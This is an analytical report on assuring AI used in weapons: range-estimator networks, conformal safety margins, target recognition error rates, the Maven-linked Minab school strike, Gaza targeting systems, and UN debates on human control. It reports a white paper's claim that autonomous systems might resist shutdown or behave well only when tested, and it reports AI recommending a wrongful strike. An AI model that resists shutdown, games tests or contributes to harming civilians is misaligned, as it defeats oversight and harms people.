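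But with seven inputs, the number of points grows as fast as it does for a table. Engineers would also need a proven limit on how quickly the real simulator's output can change, but that output may jump where a small change in conditions turns a hit into a miss.

A verifier can already prove that a network obeys simpler rules, such as that its estimate is never negative, never exceeds the longest range in the simulations, or never rises as a target turns away. A violation would expose a fault, but a network could obey all of these rules and its estimate could still be wrong by three miles.

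The practical evidence therefore combines proven rules with errors measured on fresh simulations. At the speed of the 2021 range study, another 50,000 simulations would take about seven hours, which is quick by the standards of weapons testing. With that many, an assessor can examine each altitude band and target heading separately instead of relying on one average. Engineers can already make a strong case that a network matches its simulator, although this evidence does not prove it for every input.

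### Monitors that fall back to a table

Where a full table exists, engineers can also store the cases that the network gets wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for simplified, open-source versions of horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems. Before use, a program compares the network with the table at every entry and saves each mismatch. In use, a monitor checks whether the current situation is among the saved entries. If it is, the system uses the saved answer. Otherwise, it uses the network's.

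On average, the horizontal networks gave the right answer for 99.65% of entries and the vertical ones for 97.77%. With the saved corrections, agreement was 100%. Networks and corrections together took up about 5 megabytes for the horizontal system and 223 megabytes for the vertical one, compared with the team's figure of 4 gigabytes of memory for a full table. Both systems answered in less than a tenth of a millisecond, even with the extra lookup. A less accurate network would also reach 100% with this method, but it would need a larger table of corrections.

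The 100% figure applies only to the points in the table. Real situations fall between those points, and the system rounds each one to the nearest point. Christensen and colleagues also describe a 2021 design that covered whole regions. Its engineers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes, used verifiers to check the network across each box, and kept the table's answer for every box that failed. That guarantee also covers the inputs between points, but the demonstration included only one speed for each aircraft. The 2026 systems are reduced versions too. The team estimates that the full ACAS Xu would have roughly 10,000 times as many states in each part of the table.

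A range network will rarely match a table exactly, so engineers would save only the entries where its error exceeds a tolerance. The greater obstacle is that somebody must compute the full table first, so the method saves memory on the aircraft but no simulation time. Even the ten-million-entry table described earlier, which would take 58 days to simulate, would leave neighbouring altitudes almost 5,000 feet apart. An armed force that already had a much finer table might not need a network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) explores that alternative, replacing the network with a graph of yes-or-no tests.

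A simpler monitor checks whether the inputs fall within the operating envelope, the conditions for which engineers designed and tested the system. If the aircraft is higher than any in the training data, the display can go blank or switch to a more cautious estimate. The monitor should also check combinations of inputs, such as the low launches at very high targets that the 2021 team removed from its data. Such a check takes very little effort to add, so there is little excuse for leaving it out. However, it does not catch errors in estimates made inside the envelope.

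Checking the network's answers one at a time can also miss faults in the larger system. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop, in which each piece of advice changes the aircraft's course and therefore the network's next input. They found the early prototype unsafe even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. With a range display, the loop includes the pilot, who decides whether to fly closer, wait or fire partly based on what the display shows.

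### A margin with a known success rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a set of measured errors into a safety margin. It works with any model and makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use a one-sided version to decide when a controller should switch to a safer mode. The same calculation suits a range estimate:

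1. Set aside 999 simulated launches that played no part in training the network.
2. For each launch, calculate by how much the network overstated the range, counting any underestimate as zero.
3. Sort these 999 numbers and take the 950th smallest.
4. Subtract that number from every new estimate.

Suppose the 950th smallest overestimate is 1.5 nautical miles, an invented figure. When the network estimates 14 nautical miles, the display shows 12.5.

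The corrected range is at most the simulated range in at least 95% of cases. If the new launch comes from the same source as the other 999, its overestimate is equally likely to hold any rank among all 1,000. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 950, in which case it is no larger than the margin. With n other launches and an accepted failure rate α, the margin is the overestimate ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

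Ranking only the overestimates keeps the margin small. *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) also uses a one-sided margin, though for a different problem, because a two-sided margin would use up part of the permitted 5% on harmless errors. For an aircraft avoiding an enemy's zone, engineers would instead rank the underestimates and add the margin.

The 95% is an average over possible sets of calibration launches, and the true success rate from a particular set may be higher or lower. With 999 launches the variation is small, and about 19 sets in 20 would give a true success rate between 93.6% and 96.3%. With only 19 launches, the rule selects the largest overestimate in the set, and about one set in seven would give a true success rate below 90%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa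 and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a guarantee about the individual predictor, which stays informative when data are scarce.

The average also covers all kinds of launches. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) points out that conformal methods cannot guarantee a success rate for a particular input without further assumptions. Suppose one launch in ten is against a crossing target. If the corrected range were too long in half of those launches and in none of the others, the success rate would be 95% overall but only 50% against crossing targets.

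Engineers can reduce this problem by calculating a separate margin for each type of engagement. This requires enough launches of each type, which is a serious constraint when the data come from costly experiments but not when they come from a simulator. The types still have to be chosen sensibly, because errors can also cluster within a type.

A further difficulty is that pilots are more likely to fire when the display's estimated range is long enough, so the launches they choose will include disproportionately many overestimates and will no longer resemble the 999 in the calibration set. Tabbara and colleagues face the same problem, because their controller's switching rule changes the situations the controller then meets. They calibrate a second time, on complete runs of the finished system. For a range display, engineers could put pilots in simulators with the display switched on and calibrate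 the margin on the shots the pilots choose to take.

With those precautions, engineers can provide a margin today. It protects against the network's departures from the simulator and against nothing else.

### How many live launches would be enough?

A simulator can repeat a shot from many distances to find the greatest one at which the missile reaches the target, but a live launch shows only whether the missile reaches it from a single distance. The natural measure for live launches is therefore a failure rate, where a failure means that the display showed the target in range but the missile could not reach it.

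Suppose testers make n independent launches and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5%, since any higher rate would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Launches without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
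|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% |

A series of twenty test shots would be expensive, yet even if none failed, it would rule out only failure rates above about 14%. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in those 3,000 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 1,000.

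These numbers also assume that each launch tests the estimate. If the display gives a range of 13 miles and testers fire from 8, a hit provides little evidence that the missile would hit from 13. Testers must fire from close to the edge of the estimated zone and across the conditions in which pilots will use the display. A miss may also have nothing to do with range, for example if the seeker fails, so testers need to set rules for classifying failures before they start.

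Uncertainty about the network adds to uncertainty about the missile. Suppose 20 shots from the edge of the simulated zone all arrive. The simulator could still overstate the range in up to 14% of new cases. If the network's corrected estimate also exceeds the simulated range 5% of the time, the display could be too optimistic in as many as 19% of launches.

Live launches are more useful for checking the simulator's physics. An instrumented missile records its speed, height and acceleration throughout the flight, and engineers can compare these with the simulated flight. In the toy case, where the simulator gives the missile a range of 20 units and the real one flies only 16, one such flight would probably reveal the mistake. If the simulator reproduces the thrust and drag of flights across the envelope, engineers have good reason to believe its results for the conditions in between. This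 can justify more confidence than a count of hits because it rests on an understanding of how missiles fly, but it does not yield a figure such as 1 in 1,000.

Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence. Dantas and colleagues used the Brazilian Air Force's simulation platform to check and debug the missile model for PoKER, their kill-probability model. This can catch programming errors, but the platform's own missile model has the same structure, so both may share the same wrong assumption about the missile.

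Whether this claim can be supported depends on the weapon. A programme with a mature missile, many instrumented flights and a simulator that predicts those flights well could make a reasonable case. No published engagement-zone network comes with such evidence.

### When the opponent changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. It can make an estimate wrong even if the network, the margin and the simulator were all sound when engineers tested them.

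A monitor can detect some shifts in the inputs before anybody fires, such as targets flying higher or faster than before. It can easily flag a single value outside the envelope, but it takes longer to detect a gradual drift within the envelope because it has to compare many recent cases with the calibration data.

Other shifts leave the inputs unchanged. An opponent's pilots may learn to react sooner after a launch, or the opponent may introduce an aircraft that turns harder. The positions and speeds at the moment of firing look the same as before, but the chance of a hit is lower. Monitoring can detect this only from the results of launches, which are few.

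The aid in the earlier example displays an 80% kill probability when the true figure is 55%. A monitor that counts hits over 20 launches and raises an alarm at 12 or fewer would give a false alarm about 3% of the time if the display were right. With a true figure of 55%, it would miss the problem about one time in four. By the end of the count, pilots would have fired 20 missiles relying on a wrong number, and a peacetime force may take decades to fire that many at real opponents.

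If only a small share of new launches differ from the calibration set, the conformal margin's success rate can fall by only a limited amount. If 90% of launches still resemble the calibration set and 10% are of an unfamiliar kind, the success rate remains at least 0.9 × 95%, or about 85%, even if the margin fails in every unfamiliar case. But nobody knows the share of unfamiliar launches in advance, and in war an opponent who discovers where the estimates are poor has every reason to make those cases common.

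Worst-case estimates offer some protection because they rely on assumptions about what an opponent can do rather than what it usually does. The boundary of the no-escape zone, for example, is calculated for a target that makes a hard evasive turn, so it does not depend on how often real pilots turn. Stagg and colleagues take the same approach for an aircraft avoiding a missile, drawing geometric zones around every possible launch point. Assumptions about physical limits are safer because those limits change more slowly than habits, but they can still be wrong. Worst-case estimates also give the shooter a smaller zone or the evader a longer route.

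Retraining on recent engagements would help with changes that have already happened, but it gives no assurance about the next one. For a kill probability, no one can show today that the estimate will hold against every adaptive opponent. The claim is much easier to support for a maximum range against a target that does not manoeuvre, because the definition leaves out the opponent's reaction.

### What defence frameworks ask for

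*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for the US Department of Defense that centres on an assurance case. The team comes from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and Johns Hopkins University. The main claim in every case is that the system will do its job at an acceptable level of risk throughout its service life, provided it stays within its "defined scope". Developers divide this claim into smaller ones and decide what evidence each needs.

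The process has three phases. Developers first prepare by describing the system, its users and its foreseeable misuse, and by planning how to monitor it later. They then establish assurance by repeatedly testing and improving the system until the people responsible accept the case. After the system enters service, they maintain assurance by watching for drift, reviewing incidents, and reassessing the system at regular intervals and after major changes.

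This structure suits a range estimator well, particularly because it requires combining evidence that separate offices usually collect. Kapusta and colleagues warn that a security team and a safety board can each approve a system while missing a fault that spans both their areas. For a range display, one office might approve the network's accuracy and another the missile's test record, while nobody checks whether the simulator that connects them is still current.

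The framework sets no acceptable level of performance or risk, and it lets developers choose their test methods. This flexibility is deliberate, because the same process has to serve both logistics software and weapons. Two programmes could therefore follow the framework even if one accepted 20 live shots as sufficient and the other demanded 300. An outsider who learns that a system has an approved assurance case still needs to know the numbers in it.

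Civil aviation regulators ask for more specific evidence. As Christensen and colleagues explain, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to put a measurable limit on how badly a network can perform on new inputs. EASA acknowledges in its guidance that the available theory usually gives limits too loose to be useful for large networks. Developers have shown that some machine-learning systems can satisfy conventional aviation standards up to a middle level of criticality, but those standards are not enough for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

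Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, that civil methods proven in cars, factories and energy systems would also need validation in adversarial conditions before armed forces could rely on them. They say military hardware lasts for decades while software may need updating within days, so they propose incremental certification, in which assessors re-examine only what an update affects. They expect demonstrations between 2027 and 2029, but fortiss hopes to be a partner in that work and so has an interest in promoting it.

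A surrogate network is a good candidate for incremental certification because its evidence can be separated from the simulator's. If engineers retrain the network but leave the simulator unchanged, they must repeat the formal checks, the error measurements and the margin calculation. Computers can do most of that without a launch, and the live evidence for the simulator remains valid. If the missile receives a new motor or new guidance software, the simulator needs new flight data, and engineers must repeat all the work that depends on the simulator.

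The words "defined scope" in the Pentagon proposal matter most for deciding what to approve now. An assessor could reasonably accept a display of maximum range against a non-manoeuvring target if it has a one-sided margin, an envelope monitor and a simulator validated by instrumented flights of the current missile. The same evidence would not support a displayed kill probability of 80% against a pilot who is trying to evade the missile. An assessor could accept that figure only as conditional on an assumed reaction by the pilot, stated beside it. If a program fires whenever the figure passes a threshold, no one has the chance to read that assumption and question it before launch.

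## Why is choosing a target harder to assure than estimating a range?

Physics determines whether a missile can reach a given aircraft, so engineers can check a range estimate against a simulation, and the simulation against a launch. Whether the aircraft is a lawful target depends on who is flying it, what they are doing and what is happening around them. No simulator can calculate that, so engineers have no equivalent reference for testing target-selection software.

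The first difficulty is specifying the task. The 2021 range network can be specified in one sentence: given these seven inputs, return the greatest distance at which the simulated missile reaches a target that does not manoeuvre. A specification for choosing targets might begin "return yes for enemy combatants", but it would need exceptions. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A warehouse can become a military objective when an army stores ammunition in it, and can stop being one when the ammunition is removed. Even an attack on a clear military objective is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Software would have to judge all this from sensor data and records that may not contain the relevant facts.

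Verification can check only the properties that someone has specified. A verifier might prove that a classifier never labels a slow object as a bomber, but it could not prove that the classifier never selects a civilian, because nobody can define "civilian" as a range of input values. Specifications go wrong even for simpler tasks. Katz and colleagues had to reconsider one of their ten properties for collision avoidance, where the aim is only to keep two aircraft apart.

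### How automatic target recognition works

Automatic target recognition software finds objects in sensor data and assigns each one a type. Developers collect images, people mark and label the objects of interest, and training adjusts a network until its labels match the human ones. One algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*.

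In use, the network gives each candidate object a label and a score, and the software displays those above a threshold. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the Pentagon's main targeting software drawing a yellow box around a potential target in live satellite or drone video. Lowering the threshold finds more real targets but also produces more false alarms, and a false alarm may be a family's car. Range estimation involves a similar trade-off, but between wasted missiles and missed shots.

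An operator can mistake a targeting system's confidence score for the probability that the system is right. In 2021 a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, said that an experimental targeting system had been right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, according to Air Force Times.

A test on held-out images measures how often the network agrees with the people who labelled them. If they mistakenly labelled a disused barracks as a military site, a network that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

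### Where the errors come from

Training images may not resemble the place where an armed force uses the software. *Point, click, destroy* reports from Manson's book that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where the background was jungle instead of dusty ground. This problem, called distribution shift, is harder to monitor in target selection than in range estimation. A range monitor can check seven numbers against known limits. An image contains thousands of values or more, and no simple list of limits on those values describes what Afghanistan looks like.

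Surroundings can also change during a war. In Ukraine, snow and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets caused errors in the US models. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how US staff gathered more satellite images and asked technology companies to retrain the models overnight. The effort succeeded. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that by May 2022 a US Army corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, with a record of 267 in one day. Retraining can fix such failures, but each new version of a model needs its own assurance evidence.

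Hostile status is often invisible, so developers have to use proxies such as a vehicle's type, a person's location or a pattern of phone calls. A proxy can be easy to measure and still identify the wrong people. In some countries, for example, carrying a rifle is a poor proxy for being a fighter because shepherds and shopkeepers carry rifles too. Better cameras would help the software recognize the rifle, but not determine why the person has it.

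Opponents also hide real targets and display false ones. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged, according to an article carried by Air Force Times. This is a manufacturer's impression rather than a controlled measurement. Still, an opponent can deliberately change what a target looks like, but not the air resistance that affects a range estimate. Tests on undisguised vehicles will therefore overstate how well the software performs in war. Disguise also endangers civilians, because looking like a civilian becomes weaker evidence that somebody is harmless.

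The published results for US systems vary widely:

| System and conditions | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Early Maven detections | Wrong more than half the time |
| Models used in Afghanistan | 70% success |
| Models used in the Philippines | 30% success |
| Experimental Air Force system, 2021 | About 25% correct |
| Maven overall, Pentagon data reported in 2024 | About 60% correct, against 84% for human analysts |
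| Maven in bad weather or poor visibility, same data | Below 30% correct |

These figures are old and do not show how well the software works now. CSIS reports that Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since military exercises in 2023 and 2024, but CSIS gives no current error rate. The figures also measure only whether software recognized objects, which is one part of choosing a target. A network could identify every truck correctly without indicating which ones carry soldiers.

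### Why 99% accuracy can mean that half the alarms are false

A single accuracy figure combines missed targets and false alarms. The distinction between them matters most when targets are rare. Suppose a sensor network is tracking 10,000 moving objects, of which 100 are hostile, and a classifier is right 99% of the time on both hostile and non-hostile objects.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
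|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Not hostile | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 198 | 9,802 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 198 tracks, and half of them are not hostile. It misclassifies only a small share of each kind of track, but the false alarms add up because there are 99 times as many non-hostile tracks as hostile ones. A program that never flagged anything would also be right on 99% of the tracks.

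If a share *p* of the tracks is hostile, and the classifier flags a share *s* of the hostile tracks and a share *f* of the others, the share of its flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With 10 hostile tracks in 10,000, about 9% of this classifier's flags would be correct, and with 5,000, 99% would be. The software is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot promise what share of its flags will be correct without knowing how common hostile objects will be.

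To make 95% of the flags correct in the original example, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 5 of the 9,900 non-hostile tracks, or roughly 1 in 2,000. By the earlier reasoning for missile launches, testers would need about 6,000 non-hostile tracks with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is this low. Recorded tracks are much cheaper than missiles, so 6,000 is realistic. It is harder to find tracks that resemble those of the next war and to establish the true status of each one.

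A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose another classifier, equally accurate and independent of the first, examines the 198 flagged tracks. It would confirm about 98 of the hostile tracks and about one of the others. But if both classifiers relied on the same misleading image or outdated record, the second could confirm all of the first one's mistakes.

### Can testing make autonomous weapons reliable?

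*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) argues that the software autonomous weapons use to sort potential targets into categories is unreliable in ways that testing will not reveal. Supporters expect these weapons to be more precise than people, but that precision depends on this software. Its inner workings are opaque, and its accuracy declines as the world changes. It may also pursue something other than what its designers intended, and testers can measure only the faults they think to look for. The white paper concludes that the UN's draft text puts too much confidence in testing and human oversight, and that regulators should focus on the classification algorithm instead of the weapon's outcomes.

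Results from the Philippines and Ukraine show that the concerns about opacity and declining accuracy are well founded. But the white paper itself offers little evidence and illustrates most of its risks with invented scenarios. In one, a system is ordered to reduce gunfire and attacks construction sites and fireworks because they are loud. The scenario clearly shows how a proxy such as loudness can fail, but not how often real systems fail this way.

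Colijn and Podar are mistaken to cite "grokking" as a way weapons might adapt unexpectedly in the field. Grokking happens during training, when a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. A classifier whose weights stay fixed after training does not adapt in the field.

The white paper also treats some risks as common to all autonomous weapons when they apply only to certain designs. It warns of systems that resist being switched off, or that behave well in tests but differently in use. Both risks require a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, so a classifier that labels one image at a time cannot resist being switched off. *Stop Saying "AI"*, by Wood and colleagues, warns against this kind of overgeneralization. The risks are more relevant to AI agents that plan and carry out whole missions, and developers would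 need different tests for those agents.

Testers can measure how often a classifier is wrong without knowing why, but they need a definition of a lawful target to measure against, and nobody has been able to write one. This argument is strong for a weapon that must find "combatants" in a town but much weaker for one that responds only to incoming missiles. Regulating only the algorithm would also leave out the data that people feed into it, which played a central part in the most serious known targeting error of the 2026 war with Iran.

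### Maven in the war with Iran

Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The data company Palantir now supplies the platform. US Central Command's version combined 179 data sources in 2024. Within the system, a user can select an object the software has detected, compare the aircraft or missiles available to strike it, order the strike and watch the result.

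US officials have confirmed that AI helped analysts identify potential targets in Iran (Völkerrechtsblog, *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials also said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. By 9 April the total was above 13,000, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity (2026). These figures measure the speed of the campaign, but not how many of the targets were correctly identified.

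The role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, is less clear. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Air Force Times reported that it ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reported that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000.

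None of these accounts gives an error rate for the war. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said it was unclear exactly how the tools were being used, and later reporting has not made this clear.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian harm, has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that human rights experts commissioned by the UN found "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a US war crime. As of June, the US had not officially admitted causing civilian harm there. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that the school was on an "active IRGC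 [Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps] cruise missile base", according to Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026).

Several reports trace the error to old target data. The school building had once stood inside an IRGC compound, but satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that a US analyst noted changes at the site in 2019. The analyst used a tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database.

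Accounts differ on how far AI was involved. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published in March, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. Albergotti added that AI might have prevented the error, since a closer comparison of satellite images or even an internet search could have revealed the school. A later Bloomberg investigation attributed a larger role to Maven. According to a summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still listed the site as an IRGC facility, Maven recommended attacking it, and some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

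These accounts are compatible, because people may have left a wrong entry in the database and the software may then have turned it into a recommendation. Nobody outside the investigation can say how much the recommendation mattered, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October.

If the reports are right, the strike did not require any failure of image recognition. Software could have recognized the building correctly and matched it to the right record, but the record would still have been wrong, and tests of the classifier would have found no fault. An assurance case for target selection therefore has to cover how old the records are, how corrections reach them, and whether each review uses fresh evidence. A range estimate also depends on correct data, but a single instrumented flight can expose an error in a missile's thrust figure, whereas no routine test of the weapon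 would have revealed that the building had become a school.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's army has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes them as decision aids that generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. Gospel deals mainly with buildings and Lavender with people. The systems' use is well established, but their error rates and the quality of the human review are disputed.

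The best-known account of Lavender appeared in +972 Magazine in April 2024 and relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that some reviewers spent only about 20 seconds on each. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds are probably wrong, and attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. They give this view in a footnote that cites one later article, so it does not settle the dispute.

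The magazine's sources also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza. If that figure is right, it is more useful than overall accuracy, because it measures the share of marked people who were correctly identified. But a 10% error rate across a list of 37,000 people would mean that about 3,700 were wrongly marked.

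Affiliation with Hamas would not by itself make the other 90% lawful targets, because Hamas also ran Gaza's civil administration and an affiliated person might be a clerk. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and relatives of militants because their communications resembled those of militants. The sample tested the system against affiliation, which is only a proxy for being a lawful target, and a larger sample would not have fixed that.

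### When a missile outranges identification

Range estimation and identification affect each other because a crew needs both before firing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew can reliably identify an approaching aircraft at 20 miles. If the display shows a maximum range of 15 miles, the crew will know what the aircraft is before a shot is possible. If a missile upgrade, or an error in the network, raises the displayed range to 30 miles, the display will show that a shot would work before the crew can reliably identify the aircraft. At a closing speed of 15 miles a minute, that gap lasts 40 seconds, and the crew will be under pressure to shoot during it if the aircraft may be about to fire first.

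This effect is inferred from how the two tasks fit together, and the engagement-zone studies described earlier did not test it. A simple experiment could show pilots in a simulator the same ambiguous aircraft with different displayed ranges and record how often they fire before identifying it.

A wrong identification can have serious consequences once an aircraft is within range. In 1988, for example, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. The case shows that a crew with a working weapon and correct information can still fire at the wrong aircraft, though it does not show that a range display caused the launch.

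A more accurate range estimate can make a wrong identification more dangerous, because fewer of the missiles fired at misidentified aircraft will fall short. An air force therefore cannot treat separate approvals of the range estimator and the classifier as approval of the whole system. A cautious range margin does help with both range errors and misidentification, because it delays the first possible shot and leaves more time for identification.

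### Narrow target classes

Target choice is much easier to assure if a weapon engages only a narrow class of objects with distinctive physical features. For example, an incoming anti-ship missile is small and fast and flies towards the ship. A transmitting radar has a characteristic frequency and pulse pattern. Engineers can define these features in measurable terms, record examples, and test the software on them. They can also set firm limits, such as a speed below which a defensive system will not fire, and prove that the software enforces them.

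Context matters even for a narrow class of targets such as radars. An air-traffic radar may transmit much like a military one, and a military radar may stand next to a hospital. A specification for such a class works because people make the judgements it leaves out, by deciding where and for how long the weapon may operate.

Bateman and Manson discuss an argument for accepting less precise recognition at sea, where there are fewer civilians than in a city. In a war, a force might declare a section of sea to be enemy waters, give commercial ships time to leave, and attack whatever remained. Software would then only need to detect that something was there. The argument depends on what share of the remaining vessels are enemy ones. If 20 fishing boats stay behind among 100 enemy vessels, one detection in six is a civilian boat, however good the detector is. The force would need evidence that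 the civilian boats had left, which tests of the software cannot provide.

Even recognizing warships has proved difficult. Manson reports that Maven algorithms adapted for drones could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer, but that automatic target recognition on the drones had not succeeded. Part of the problem was fitting the software to many different types of drone.

Autonomous targeting is easiest to assure when the targets are incoming missiles. Few civilian objects fly like them, nobody is on board, and an assessor can test the system against recorded flights of missiles and airliners. The system could still mistake friendly aircraft for missiles, so the tests must also include friendly aircraft, especially ones flying fast towards the ship.

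## What does human control mean when a machine computes the shot?

Autonomous targeting may be easiest to assure against incoming missiles, but they leave people the least time to decide. Governments in the UN talks broadly accept that people must control weapons that select their own targets, but they disagree about what people must be able to do, and when. Even Russia, which opposes new restrictions, called human control important at a September 2026 meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, though it wanted each state to choose the form.

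### The competing phrases

"Meaningful human control" is the most demanding phrase in common use. It appears in the full title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross, and many campaigners prefer it too. *Box V* (2026), a statement to the UN expert group by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, gives the main reason: people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they meaningfully control it. The coalition counts users' working understanding of the system as part of that control.

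The phrase "human control" has no agreed definition. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes four common elements from earlier reviews. Operators need training and clear information. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to understand what they see. The system must be predictable and extensively tested, and a framework of accountability must cover its whole life. A missile battery would therefore need a crew that knows when the range estimate is unreliable and has time to stop an engagement. Half a second would not be enough, even if the battery were well tested.

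US policy is looser. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum level and does not require a person to approve every shot. It does require a system to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If the system cannot, it must stop or ask for further input. A commander could meet the "appropriate levels" standard by studying the airspace, setting the battery's limits and switching it on. This flexibility lets one policy cover very different weapons, but two assessors could disagree about what level is appropriate and be unable to settle it from the wording.

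The UN expert group (the GGE on LAWS) began 2026 with a third wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its December 2025 draft attached specific measures to this wording. A person would assess the legal obligations. Those responsible would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The system could not significantly change its own mission parameters without a person, and either people could deactivate it in time or it would neutralize itself. "Context-appropriate" means the amount of control can vary, so a battery beside an airport would need more control than one on an empty stretch of sea.

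The United States objected that this was a new term and not a requirement of existing law, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks. US diplomats said that states interpret human control differently, and that the group should instead spell out existing legal duties and practical measures. The chair later moved the phrase from the draft's section on existing law to its section on duties specific to autonomous weapons (*CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*).

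By September the argument was about word order. The chair proposed "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only the judgment. In the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel welcomed the change because the older order could suggest continuous human control of a system in operation. The UK argued that direct human action is only one way armed forces control their weapons. Canada and Greece preferred the older order but could accept the new one. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to attach "human" to both words.

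The order matters in practice for a missile battery. If the control itself must be human, somebody has to be able to act on the battery. But if only the judgment must be human, a software rule that blocks launches outside a given sector can count as control, as long as a person chose the sector.

The group adopted a final report with the new order on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In August, ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the requirements for testing, predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful. The chair's summary still includes a requirement that people can understand how these weapons will be used and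 what effects to expect. The deletion still weakens the text, because a commander can set limits on a system without being able to predict what it will do within them.

### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They argue that direct control depends on communication links that an enemy can jam, and that it slows systems whose main advantage is speed. Their model is mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to proceed. A commander might order a battery to protect a port until noon and never fire into an airline corridor. The software would then choose its own targets and shots.

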